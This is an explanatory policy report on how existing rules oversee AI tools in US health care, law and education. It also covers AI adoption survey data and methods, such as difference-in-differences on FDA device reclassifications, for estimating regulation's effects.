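# Regulated sectors as natural experiments in AI oversight: health care, law and education

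## What rules do AI tools face in health care, law and education?

Health care, law and education were regulated long before they used AI. In the United States, state boards license doctors, state courts admit lawyers, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated medical devices under its present system since 1976. Hospitals now use AI software to read scans, lawyers use it to draft court filings, and some states use it to grade exam essays. These tools mostly fall under rules that legislators wrote for other purposes.

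The rules for AI tools differ between sectors and change over time, which makes them useful for studying the effects of oversight. In a natural experiment, a rule changes for some cases but not for similar ones, so researchers can estimate its effect without a planned trial. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared kinds of medical device that the FDA had moved into a less strictly regulated category with similar kinds that it had not moved. There is much less evidence of this sort for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are not sold for one stated use.

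### One error in each sector

In January 2019 a hospital patient had a HeartFlow Analysis, in which software estimates blood flow through the heart's arteries from a CT scan. The result was negative, but the patient later had serious chest pain and went for a CT scan. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found the case in the FDA's database of device problems. Chest pain after a negative result does not prove that the software missed a blockage. If it had missed one, the doctor who looked at the images might have noticed. Otherwise, probably nobody would have noticed until the patient got worse. The hospital would have to report a serious injury to the manufacturer, which would have to report it to the FDA. If the patient sued, the defendants would most likely be the doctor and the hospital.

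In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case involving invented citations, lawyers in a New York federal court cited cases that a chatbot had made up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes how the judge sanctioned them in 2023 for failing to verify the citations. Anyone with a legal database can find such an error, and the other side has a strong incentive to check. No agency collects reports about the chatbot. The lawyer must correct the false statement to the court and faces any penalty.

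In July 2025 a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state exam, the MCAS, did not match what they had written. An AI program had given one essay zero out of seven; an assistant superintendent re-read it and gave it a six. The state eventually put the number of wrongly scored essays at about 1,400 out of 750,000, Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), and the testing contractor, Cognia, handled the rescoring. The teacher could object because the state sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems. Such reports are voluntary, whereas medical device manufacturers have a duty to report problems. A pupil who wanted compensation would have had a hard case to make.

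### Six instruments

Premarket review is a regulator's check of a product before its maker may sell it. It falls on the manufacturer, and it depends heavily on the intended use, the purpose the maker states for the product. Professional licensing is permission to practise, which a state gives to a person and can take away for misconduct. It therefore acts at the start of a career and again when somebody complains. Accreditation does for an institution roughly what a licence does for a person: an outside body checks a hospital or a school against a set of standards, usually every few years. (Cognia, the contractor in Massachusetts, is also one of the largest accreditors of American schools.)

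Once a tool is in use, an auditor can examine it. An audit checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and is done by someone other than the team that built it. It can cover a single piece of software, which accreditation rarely does. Under incident reporting, makers or users must tell someone about a failure. This feeds postmarket surveillance, the collection of reports about a product's failures once it is in use. Both depend on the detection rate, the share of failures that someone notices, because a wrong answer that looks right produces no report.

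Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, comes last. It depends on an injured person who knows about the injury, can trace it to somebody's fault and thinks the sum is worth a lawsuit. But it can affect behavior much earlier, since a firm or doctor who fears a lawsuit may take more care.

These instruments also interfere with each other. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many injury claims under state law. Rogers explains that a manufacturer that goes through that review gains protection from these claims, while the maker of a low-risk device does not. A researcher who studies a change in device review may therefore also be studying a change in liability.

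### Health care

The FDA regulates software only if it meets the legal definition of a device, which Congress narrowed in 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the definition now excludes administrative software, electronic patient records and some clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient. Decision support is excluded only if it meets several conditions, including that the clinician can independently check the basis for the recommendation.

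Everything inside the definition belongs to one of three classes:

- Class I devices have minimal potential for harm. An elastic bandage is an example, and its maker can normally sell it without any review.
- Class II devices carry moderate risk, and most of them need 510(k) clearance.
- Class III devices sustain life, sit inside the body or could otherwise pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. They need premarket approval.

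The two routes differ in what the maker has to prove. For 510(k) clearance, the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (the "predicate") in intended use, technology and, where needed, test performance. For premarket approval, the maker must supply valid scientific evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective, according to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*. A third route, De Novo classification, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. Rogers cites a survey in which 204 mostly young firms estimated their costs in 2010, with averages of $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for one that needed premarket approval.

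Nearly all AI medical devices authorised by the FDA have taken the cheaper 510(k) route. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. Twenty-two of the De Novo grants created new product categories, in which the FDA later issued 181 clearances. Alshahrani also cites earlier research that traced many AI devices back, through the chain of predicates used to justify their clearance, to devices without AI. For a hospital, clearance thus means that a tool resembles an accepted one. Some 510(k) applications include clinical evidence, but the FDA does not always require it.

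FDA reviewers look at a device at one point in time, but AI software changes. A maker that alters a device generally has to go back to the agency. Since 2022, though, the law has let makers describe planned changes in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan", and then make them without a new application.

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that it may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or within five working days if the public needs urgent protection. The manufacturer must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it recurred. Under the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the agency and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer alone, but they don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors' offices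 are exempt from these reporting duties. So if a radiologist catches a wrong AI reading before anyone is hurt, these rules don't require the hospital to report it.

Separate rules apply to the people who use the device. State medical boards license doctors, and patients can sue doctors for malpractice. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, defines malpractice as professional negligence in which a clinician departs from the standard of care and the patient suffers harm. That standard is the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances.

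AI makes that standard harder to define. Most legal experts regard an AI that suggests a diagnosis as a tool and hold the doctor responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. A doctor who follows bad advice may be negligent, but once a tool becomes accurate and common enough, so may one who ignores good advice. The maker can in principle face a product-liability suit, and the protection from such suits under *Riegel* is weaker for the 510(k) devices that make up most of the market. AJMC (2026), a health-care news outlet, reported in March that in practice legal responsibility still rests largely with physicians, and one interviewee said that software companies typically have little legal exposure.

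The FDA is considering an idea that would blur the line between approving a product and licensing a person. By September 2026 the agency had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, MedTech Dive reported. The range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. In August the FDA therefore published a discussion paper that suggests a "competency-based" review, loosely modelled on how doctors are examined and credentialed. Makers would meet benchmarks and then confirm the device's performance in clinical settings. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), devices might be measured against the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or against the median clinician in practice, which sounds like a considerably lower bar. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a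 device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. These ideas are not policy, and on the web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal power to carry them out.

### Law

No agency reviews legal software before sale. A company can sell lawyers a research tool that sometimes cites nonexistent cases, subject to ordinary contract and consumer law. The courts will hold the lawyer who relied on it responsible.

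A lawyer needs a state licence to practise, which usually requires a degree from an accredited law school, a bar exam and a character check. Disciplinary authorities can suspend or revoke the licence. States ban unauthorised practice, so people without a licence may not represent others in court or give them legal advice. Definitions of legal advice vary between states and can be unclear in borderline cases. In many places a company may sell a blank form but may not tell a customer which form suits their case, which is the kind of question people ask chatbots.

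Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure imposes the duty that matters most for invented citations. A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every filing in a federal civil case. By signing, they certify that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the factual claims have support and the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The rule makes no exception for errors made by the signer's software. The American Bar Association, the profession's national body, took the same approach in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which applied the existing duties of competence, confidentiality, communication and candour to generative tools. Some federal courts have also issued standing orders requiring lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI and certify that they verified the output.

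Clients can also sue a careless lawyer for malpractice, but they usually have to show that the case would have gone better without the mistake, which is difficult if the case was weak to begin with.

Darapaneni and colleagues think this arrangement is complete for a tool that drafts documents but leaves a gap for an AI agent that files them by itself, because no bar council has said whether a lawyer may delegate a filing to one. The gap may be narrower than they suggest in American federal courts, where somebody still has to sign a filing.

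### Education

American education law regulates pupils' data in some detail but barely addresses the accuracy of grading programs. The central statute is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974. Schools that take federal education money may not release a pupil's records without consent from a parent, or from the student if an adult. An exception lets a school share records with a contractor that does work the school would otherwise do itself, provided the school keeps direct control over how the contractor uses them. Most AI vendors rely on this exception. The ultimate penalty for violating the act is the school's loss of federal funds, and families cannot sue under it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 applies directly to companies, requiring online services for children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data. Many states have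 added their own student-privacy laws.

A program that gives good essays a zero could still comply with all of these laws. The limited check on quality happens at purchase, when a state or school district describes what it wants, compares bids and signs a contract. Officials who want an accuracy target or a human second reader have to ask for it. Massachusetts moved slowly. State officials first raised automated essay scoring with the state board in May 2018 and were still running analyses in January 2019, according to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019). Under the system in use in 2025, a human also scores 10% of the essays to check for discrepancies. New Jersey has gone further with automated scoring. Its education department's spokesman has said that about 90% of essays on the state's exams had no human scorer even before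 a new testing format arrived, according to ClassCloud, a vendor's newsletter and therefore a weaker source.

Rules for classroom tools are mostly set locally. The country has roughly 13,000 school districts, most of them governed by elected boards that approve large contracts and decide whether pupils may use chatbots. States license teachers and many schools are accredited, but neither process normally involves testing software.

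Liability is weak in education. Since the 1970s American courts have mostly rejected claims of "educational malpractice", reasoning that teaching has no agreed standard of care and that a pupil can fail to learn for many reasons. A wrong exam score is easier to prove than bad teaching, and in 2002 a scoring company settled with Minnesota students who had failed an exam because it misgraded their tests. A grading error that takes a point or two off an essay does much less visible damage.

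### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU relies more on regulating the product than the United States does in all three sectors. Its device regulation places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class, and private certifiers called notified bodies do the checking that the FDA does in the United States. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for medical AI, which are checked in the same assessment. The Act also covers law and education, where American law has no product review. Its high-risk uses include systems that help judges research or apply the law and systems that evaluate what students have learned. A program that grades exams would count as high-risk, but a lawyer's drafting tool generally would not. A revised directive on product liability also treats software as a product, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December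 2026.

Britain differs most in law. In England and Wales, only a few activities need a licence, such as conducting litigation or appearing in court, and general legal advice is not one of them. A company can therefore offer AI legal advice there that might count as unauthorised practice in an American state. In education, Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, said in 2024 that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of a student's work. New Jersey's scoring would break that rule. Great Britain still regulates medical devices under 2002 regulations derived from older EU law.

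### The American rules side by side

In the United States, health care regulates both products and people, law regulates mainly people, and education regulates mainly data and institutions.

| Instrument | Health care | Law | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product approval (before sale) | 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval for devices | None | None; buyers set terms in contracts |
| Licensing of people (before and during practice) | Doctors, through state boards | Lawyers, plus the ban on unauthorised practice | Teachers, with little bearing on software |
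| Accreditation (at intervals) | Hospitals | Law schools | Schools and districts |
| Audit (during use) | FDA inspections of manufacturers | None for AI tools | Human re-scoring of samples in some state tests |
| Incident reporting (after a failure) | Manufacturers and hospitals | Lawyers must correct false statements to a court | Data breaches in many states; no general duty for wrong grades |
| Liability (after harm) | Malpractice, mostly on doctors and hospitals; some product liability | Court sanctions and malpractice, on lawyers | Weak; courts mostly reject educational malpractice |
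| Data rules (during use) | Patient privacy law | Duty of confidentiality | Student privacy law, the main federal control |

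## Is AI adoption slower in regulated sectors, and do the rules explain it?

Health care has the heaviest rules of the three sectors, and people often describe it as slow to adopt AI. Data from 2025 supported this. TechTarget, a trade news site, reported an analysis of Census Bureau data in which about 8.3% of health care firms used AI that year. The rate was 23.2% in information services, 19.2% in professional, scientific and technical services, 15.1% in education and 11.6% in finance and insurance.

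These sectors use AI more than most, though, so nearly any other industry would look slow beside them. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, put the adoption rate for all American firms at around 9% in mid-2025, and health care was only just below average.

### What firms report

These figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers about 1.2 million businesses in rotation, each once every 12 weeks. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks in "producing goods or services". A clinic that used AI only to write letters or chase unpaid bills could truthfully answer no. The bureau then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the national rate roughly doubled. Allen found that the reported rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in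 manufacturing, so the old ranking of sectors partly reflected how well the question fitted each one.

The table shows figures from the old question beside those from the new one. Most of the newer figures are from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers surveys up to 3 May. The newer figures for professional services and education are from Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026), and the one for health care is from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the census data kept by the consultancy Kent Applied.

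| Sector | 2025, "producing goods or services" | First months of 2026, "any of its business functions" |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 23.2% | 39.7% |
| Professional services | 19.2% | Nearly 40% |
| Education | 15.1% | Slightly below professional services |
| Finance and insurance | 11.6% | 33.9% |
| Health care and social assistance | 8.3% | About 22% |
| All firms | About 9% | 19.8% |

Health care has since stayed close to the average. In the survey covering the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of health care firms had used AI, against 24.6% of all firms. The survey's wording then changed again, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the survey now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. In the first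 survey with the new wording, the health care figure fell three points to 24.6%, while the figure for all firms hardly moved. In the next survey, covering the two weeks to 1 November, the figures were 25.3% for health care and 25.0% for all firms. A difference that small isn't meaningful in a survey like this, but health care clearly doesn't lag the average firm.

AI use also varies widely within health care. According to Kent Applied, nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient providers. The sector average also includes child care and other social services, but excludes drug companies, which probably use AI heavily but count as manufacturers.

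Finance has adopted AI quickly under heavy regulation, so strict rules don't necessarily keep AI out. Banks and insurers need licences, must hold minimum capital and undergo regular examinations by their supervisors. Yet a third of firms in the sector use AI, and Allen found that the rate under the old question grew by 127% in the year to September 2025, compared with a median of 76% across five large industries. A comparison between sectors can't rule out that finance would have adopted AI even faster under lighter rules.

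The survey is much less informative about law and schools. It groups lawyers with accountants, engineers, advertising agencies and computer firms under professional services, with no separate rate for lawyers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a sample of employer businesses. A public school district isn't a business in the ordinary sense, so the high education figure probably describes private schools, tutoring companies and training firms more than the public schools that most American children attend.

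### Why surveys of doctors give much higher figures

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% named at least one use of AI, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The comparison with 2023 isn't exact, because that year's survey didn't offer "unsure" as an answer and the list of possible uses has since grown from 15 to 17, but use among doctors still nearly doubled in about two and a half years. The AMA's headline was that over 80% used AI professionally, double the share in 2023, but that figure (81%) covers "any awareness or use" and includes the 9% of doctors who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered.

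Only about a quarter of health care firms use AI, compared with 72% of doctors. Most of the gap arises because one survey counts firms and the other counts doctors. If nine doctors each practised alone without AI, and all 91 doctors in one hospital group used it, 10% of firms but 91% of doctors would be using AI.

Real American firms are nearly this lopsided. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, by Allen's figures, and about 57% of firms have fewer than five employees. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a special supplement to the census survey and found an adoption rate of 18% when they counted each firm equally and 32% when they weighted firms by number of employees.

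Other differences also lower the census figure. The census question covers only the past two weeks, and some respondents may still read it as asking about substantial use. The person who fills in the form may not know whether colleagues use AI, and in late 2025 about one in ten respondents answered "do not know". Bonney and colleagues also found that workers used AI for some task in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using it as a business. The supplement's response rate was only about 10%, so non-response could have shifted these figures in either direction.

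Spending data give yet another adoption rate. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers may not be typical. Anyone quoting an adoption rate for a regulated sector therefore needs to compare it with a rate for other sectors from the same survey. The AMA surveyed only doctors, so its 72% can't show whether medicine is ahead of other sectors or behind them.

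Health care lags in surveys that compare workers across industries. In August 2025, Gallup asked 23,068 American workers whether they used AI at work at least a few times a year. eWeek's *Which Jobs Are Using AI the Most?* reports that 76% did in technology, 58% in finance, 57% in professional services and 37% in health care. EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) reports that a Census Bureau household survey in March 2026 also found lower use among health care workers than among others.

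Health regulation probably doesn't explain this. In the Gallup survey, health care came between retail (33%) and manufacturing (38%), two sectors where few workers need a professional licence. Many people in all three sectors spend the day on their feet, so a nurse or care assistant has fewer chances to use a chatbot than an accountant. After statistical adjustment, the widest gap in the March survey was in generating ideas, followed by administrative work. Medical device rules don't restrict brainstorming or paperwork, though a hospital worried about patient privacy might.

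The best-known figures for lawyers and teachers are older. In the American Bar Association's technology survey, 30% of lawyers said they used AI tools in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. A Gallup poll for the Walton Family Foundation found that 60% of public-school teachers had used AI for their work during the 2024–25 school year. If AI use has grown roughly as fast among lawyers and teachers as among doctors, both figures are now too low.

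### Which tasks came first

In 2024 about as many doctors used AI to help with diagnosis (12%) as to summarise medical research and standards of care (13%). By early 2026 the share for research summaries had tripled to 39%, while diagnosis had reached only 17%. Doctors' other common uses also involve text:

- 30% use AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes.
- 28% use it for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes.
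- 28% use it to summarise patients' charts.
- 19% use it to draft replies to patients' messages.

This pattern roughly follows the legal boundary between administrative software, which the FDA doesn't regulate, and diagnostic software, which it generally does. (A later section covers how that boundary affects what developers build.) The FDA also hadn't authorised any diagnostic version of the generative AI behind the boom in summaries.

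The same pattern could have arisen without regulation. Language models are good at text, and a doctor who was in the room can check a visit note in a minute or two. A missed tumour is much harder to spot than an error in a note, and does far more damage. Many specialties also have few diagnostic products to buy. Insurers generally pay for a medical service, not for the software behind it, so a practice has most reason to buy tools that save staff time.

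Regulated sectors might lag in how much they let AI do alone, since mistakes by unsupervised software in diagnosis, legal representation or grading could do real harm. The AMA's question doesn't distinguish between a diagnostic tool whose every answer a doctor checks and one that nobody checks. The census supplement comes closer to measuring this, although it covers all industries together. Two-thirds of AI-using firms said that they used it only to assist with tasks, and about 10% said that AI had taken over something an employee used to do. Most firms therefore keep a person involved even though the great majority face no licensing rule that would require it, so medical regulation can't simply be assumed to explain AI's low autonomy in medicine.

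The rules partly explain the limits on AI in law. Software can't hold a licence or sign a filing in federal court, so an AI can't lawfully represent a client there, however good it is. No similar rule requires a person to grade school essays, and Massachusetts and, reportedly, New Jersey leave most of that grading to software. Education has the weakest rules on accuracy of the three sectors, and unsupervised grading is already routine in parts of American state testing.

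That is what one would expect if rules limit AI's autonomy more than its use. But the evidence comes from one task in two states, and scoring hundreds of thousands of essays was always a good candidate for automation. Companies sold software for it long before chatbots existed.

### Other reasons for slow adoption

Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison averaged six census surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in each size group below 50. A big hospital can spread the cost of choosing, installing and checking a tool over thousands of patients, which a solo doctor or a two-lawyer firm can't do. Use also varies by sector. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

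A related explanation is that some sectors are more digitised than others. AI is easiest to add where the work already consists of data and documents, which is more true of software, accounting and banking than of nursing homes. Garcia Luna makes this point about the sectors in general. It would also explain why finance and care homes differ so much in AI adoption although both have plenty of rules.

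Lack of skill may also hold firms back. About a quarter of the doctors in the AMA survey had received no AI training, and of those who had received some, only 11% said they had received a lot.

In the census supplement, firms that don't plan to use AI most often said that it did not apply to their business. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists not knowing what AI can do as the second most common reason. Garcia Luna reports that roughly 20% of these firms nationally gave that reason, and a similar share cited safety concerns. But a manager may say that AI "doesn't apply" because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that the law forbids it, and a safety concern may be a fear of lawsuits. Garcia Luna speculates that professional liability may help explain why businesses use AI so little in legal and compliance work.

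Doctors are more explicit about liability. The AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability rules came first on average, followed by monitoring of tools already on the market and then by more FDA oversight of AI devices. In a separate question, 88% said it was important for a trusted body to validate a tool's safety and effectiveness. If these answers are sincere, some regulation would speed up adoption, because doctors who can't test software themselves need someone else to do it. However, every option in the ranking question added or clarified a rule, so doctors who wanted fewer rules couldn't say so.

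### An experiment on managers

Surveys like these can't separate the effect of a rule from the effects of a sector's other features. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) tried to isolate the effect of rules by randomly assigning managers different information. They recruited managers online in August 2019 and, after removing unsuitable and careless responses, kept 1,245 from American businesses with at least 50 employees. About 42% worked in health care, pharmaceuticals or biotechnology, 39% in retail or wholesale, and the rest in transport.

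Everyone read a short introduction about companies' growing use of AI. The control group then read a paragraph on the need to think about bias, safety, privacy and explainability, with no mention of regulation. Each of the other four groups, all about the same size, read about one kind of rule instead:

- **General AI law:** the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make large firms assess their AI systems and disclose the results.
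- **The sector's own agency:** the FDA for health care, the road safety regulator for transport or the Federal Trade Commission for retail.
- **Existing law:** a reminder that negligence, employment and civil rights law already apply to AI.
- **Data privacy:** California's new consumer privacy law.

The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the following year, from zero to ten or more. The average was 3.4. Reading about the general AI law lowered the number by 0.55, or about 16%. The reminder of existing law lowered it more, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The privacy text had a clear negative effect only after the researchers controlled for a full set of firm and personal characteristics. Reading about the sector's own agency had a smaller negative effect that could have been due to chance.

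Mentioning that somebody could sue under existing law was enough to make managers more cautious, even without a new rule. That fits with doctors' concern about liability, and it means that existing law may still affect sectors that have no special AI rules.

Lee and colleagues take the weak result for agencies as a sign that specific rules deter firms less than broad ones. The texts managers read don't really support that comparison. Health care managers read that the FDA would examine AI products before sale, but transport managers read that their regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers and preferred voluntary guidance. The transport text is closer to a promise of deregulation, so averaging the two groups could easily hide an effect of premarket review.

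Responses also differed by industry and firm size. In retail, all four texts cut planned adoption by roughly 23% to 28%. In health care, the general law and the reminder of existing law reduced planned adoption, while the privacy text had no significant effect. None of the texts had a significant effect in transport, but that group was the smallest. The reductions came mainly from firms with revenue below $10 million.

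Reading about regulation also changed how managers planned to spend money. Those who read about the general law put three percentage points more of their AI budget into developing a strategy, taking most of it from staff training and outside AI packages. All four groups attached more importance to safety. In health care, reading about the general law or the FDA made managers more likely to say they would file AI patents.

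The study measured what managers said in a seven-minute online survey, just after they had read a paragraph about the rules. In their Brookings summary of the published version, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers acknowledged that they had studied intentions and not behaviour, and described all four texts as lowering the intention to adopt AI. The journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), shifted the emphasis from adoption towards managers' ethical concerns. The experiment predates ChatGPT by three years, and managers who now use AI every day might react quite differently. The study is decent evidence that the prospect of legal trouble makes some managers hesitate, but it doesn't show how many of them would have gone on to buy the software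 anyway.

### Regulation and adoption in Europe

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared firms' actual adoption of AI across 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. They examined how the share of firms using AI varied with the obstacles firms reported, their skills and organisation, the ages of their workers and several kinds of government policy.

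National policies are hard to study this way because countries differ in so many other ways. The researchers therefore compared industries that a policy should affect to different degrees. Strict rules on dismissing workers, for example, should matter most where staff turnover is high. If such rules slow adoption, the gap in adoption between high-turnover and low-turnover industries should be wider in countries with strict rules than in countries with loose ones. This approach is related to difference-in-differences, which compares changes in affected and unaffected groups and which the next section explains. It is less convincing here because the study measured policies at the start of the period and didn't follow a particular rule as it changed.

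Practical obstacles had the strongest negative link with adoption. These included missing data, lack of expertise, technology that didn't fit existing systems, and a belief that AI wouldn't be useful. They became more important over the period, while cost and a combined measure of legal uncertainty, ethical concerns and privacy became less important. Cette and colleagues warn that the direction of cause between the obstacles and adoption is unclear, because a firm may discover that it lacks experts only once it starts using AI.

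The researchers did find lower adoption under some kinds of regulation: strict dismissal rules in high-turnover industries, heavy regulation of digital markets, and rules that limit competition among suppliers of things like energy, communications and business services. They argue that limiting competition among these suppliers makes AI more expensive to use and weakens the pressure on firms to improve.

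None of these policies resembles device approval, a lawyer's licence or a human check on exam scores, so the study can't show whether relaxing medical device rules would bring more AI into hospitals. It does suggest that a hospital without usable data or trained staff would gain little from the change.

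## How can the effect of a rule be isolated, and what happened when device review was relaxed?

Hospitals, law firms and schools differ in much more than their rules. If AI tools failed less often in hospitals than in schools, device review might be the reason, but so might the doctors who notice odd results. With only three sectors and dozens of differences between them, no statistical method can isolate the effect of the rules.

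Narrower comparisons isolate a rule's effect better. Researchers can compare products on either side of a legal line, follow one product before and after a rule changes, or compare similar places with different rules.

Contact lenses allow two of these comparisons at once. In 1994 the FDA announced that daily-wear soft lenses would move from Class III, its strictest category of device, to Class II. Extended-wear lenses, which people can sleep in, stayed in Class III. Rogers wrote on the economics website ProMarket in 2023 that the number of new daily-wear lenses rose sharply after the change, while the number of new extended-wear lenses held steady. The FDA had decided almost a decade earlier that daily-wear lenses were safe enough for the change, but bureaucratic hurdles delayed it. The delay helps researchers because it suggests that the timing of the change had little to do with any sudden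 advance in lens technology.

### Subtracting one change from another

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one. Suppose a regulator stops reviewing software that estimates bone age from X-rays but keeps reviewing software that measures the heart. The table gives invented numbers of new products per year.

| | Before | After | Change |
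|---|---|---|---|
| Bone software (review dropped) | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Heart software (review kept) | 12 | 15 | +3 |
| Estimated effect of dropping review | | | +5 |

After the rule change, there were eight more bone software products a year. Heart software also increased, by three products a year, although its rules had not changed, perhaps because image recognition had improved. Subtracting those three, rather than attributing all eight to the rule change, gives an estimated effect of five products a year.

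The estimate assumes that bone software would also have gained three products without the rule change, which nobody can check directly. Researchers usually look at whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. Even if they did, the estimate would be wrong if insurers started paying for bone-age readings in the same year the rule changed.

The estimated effect also depends on the choice of scale. If bone software had grown by 25%, as heart software did, it would have reached 12.5 products, making the effect 5.5 rather than 5. That difference matters little here, but it can become very large when counts start close to zero, as they do in data on device injuries.

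### Why the number of reported failures can mislead

A new product leaves a record when its maker launches it. A failure leaves one only if somebody notices it and reports it:

**recorded failures = uses × error rate × detection rate × reporting rate**

The error rate is the share of uses in which the tool is wrong. The reporting rate is the share of noticed failures that someone passes on to whoever keeps the count.

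Suppose doctors use a tool 10,000 times a year, and a new rule requires its developer to test it better and hospitals to check its output. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the detection rate rises from 40% to 80%, and people report every error they notice.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 50 |
| Errors that someone notices | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that nobody notices | 60 | 10 |
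| Recorded failures | 40 | 40 |

A regulator who looked only at the recorded count would conclude that the rule had done nothing, although errors had halved and unnoticed errors had fallen by five-sixths. If lighter review brings more products onto the market, recorded failures may rise simply because people use the devices more. A rule that discouraged reporting would look like a success because it would lower the count, even if errors had not fallen.

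Difference-in-differences can still give the wrong answer when reporting rates change, even if they change equally for both groups. Suppose one kind of device has 10 real failures a year and another has 20, and those numbers stay constant while the share of failures that reaches the database rises from 10% to 50% for both. Recorded failures rise from 1 to 5 for the first kind and from 2 to 10 for the second. Subtracting the second change from the first gives 4 − 8 = −4, so the first kind appears to have improved by four failures a year when its safety hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened in the data behind the most detailed study of device review.

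### Devices that moved down a class

In that study, Rogers compiled every FDA reclassification from 1980 to 2015. The main analysis in the December 2025 version covers two kinds of change. On its own initiative, the FDA moved twelve device types from Class III to Class II, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography systems and spinal fusion implants. Their makers then generally needed 510(k) clearance instead of full premarket approval. A much larger batch, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998, and most of their makers no longer needed any review.

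Rogers's main analysis excludes cases in which manufacturers had petitioned for the move. A company has the most reason to petition when it has a product ready to sell, and patent filings for those devices did jump in the same year as the announcement.

Each reclassified type needs a comparison group, and Rogers used three:

- **Matched devices** never changed class and had similar records in the five years before the event, for example similar numbers of patents or adverse events.
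- **Similar devices** treat comparable conditions at comparable risk, as extended-wear lenses do for daily-wear lenses.
- **Later-reclassified devices** moved down only after the study period, so the FDA eventually judged them suitable for the same change.

Rogers prefers the matched group. The outcome data come from patents, FDA applications, insurance claims and the FDA's public database of device problems. In the decade before reclassification, the reclassified devices and their matched controls followed similar trends in innovation.

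The table shows the main results with matched controls. The figures are yearly averages for one device type.

| Outcome | Class III to II: before, then change | Class II to I: before, then change |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | 8.3, up 11.6 | 16.5, up 10.4 (could be chance) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95, up 3.0 | No data, since review ended |
| Firms patenting for the first time | 3.9, up 6.4 | 7.5, up 5.4 |
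| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down roughly 30% |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25, up 3.0 | 0.14, down 1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08, up 0.9 (weak evidence) | 0.21, down 0.4 (weak evidence) |

### More products and more firms

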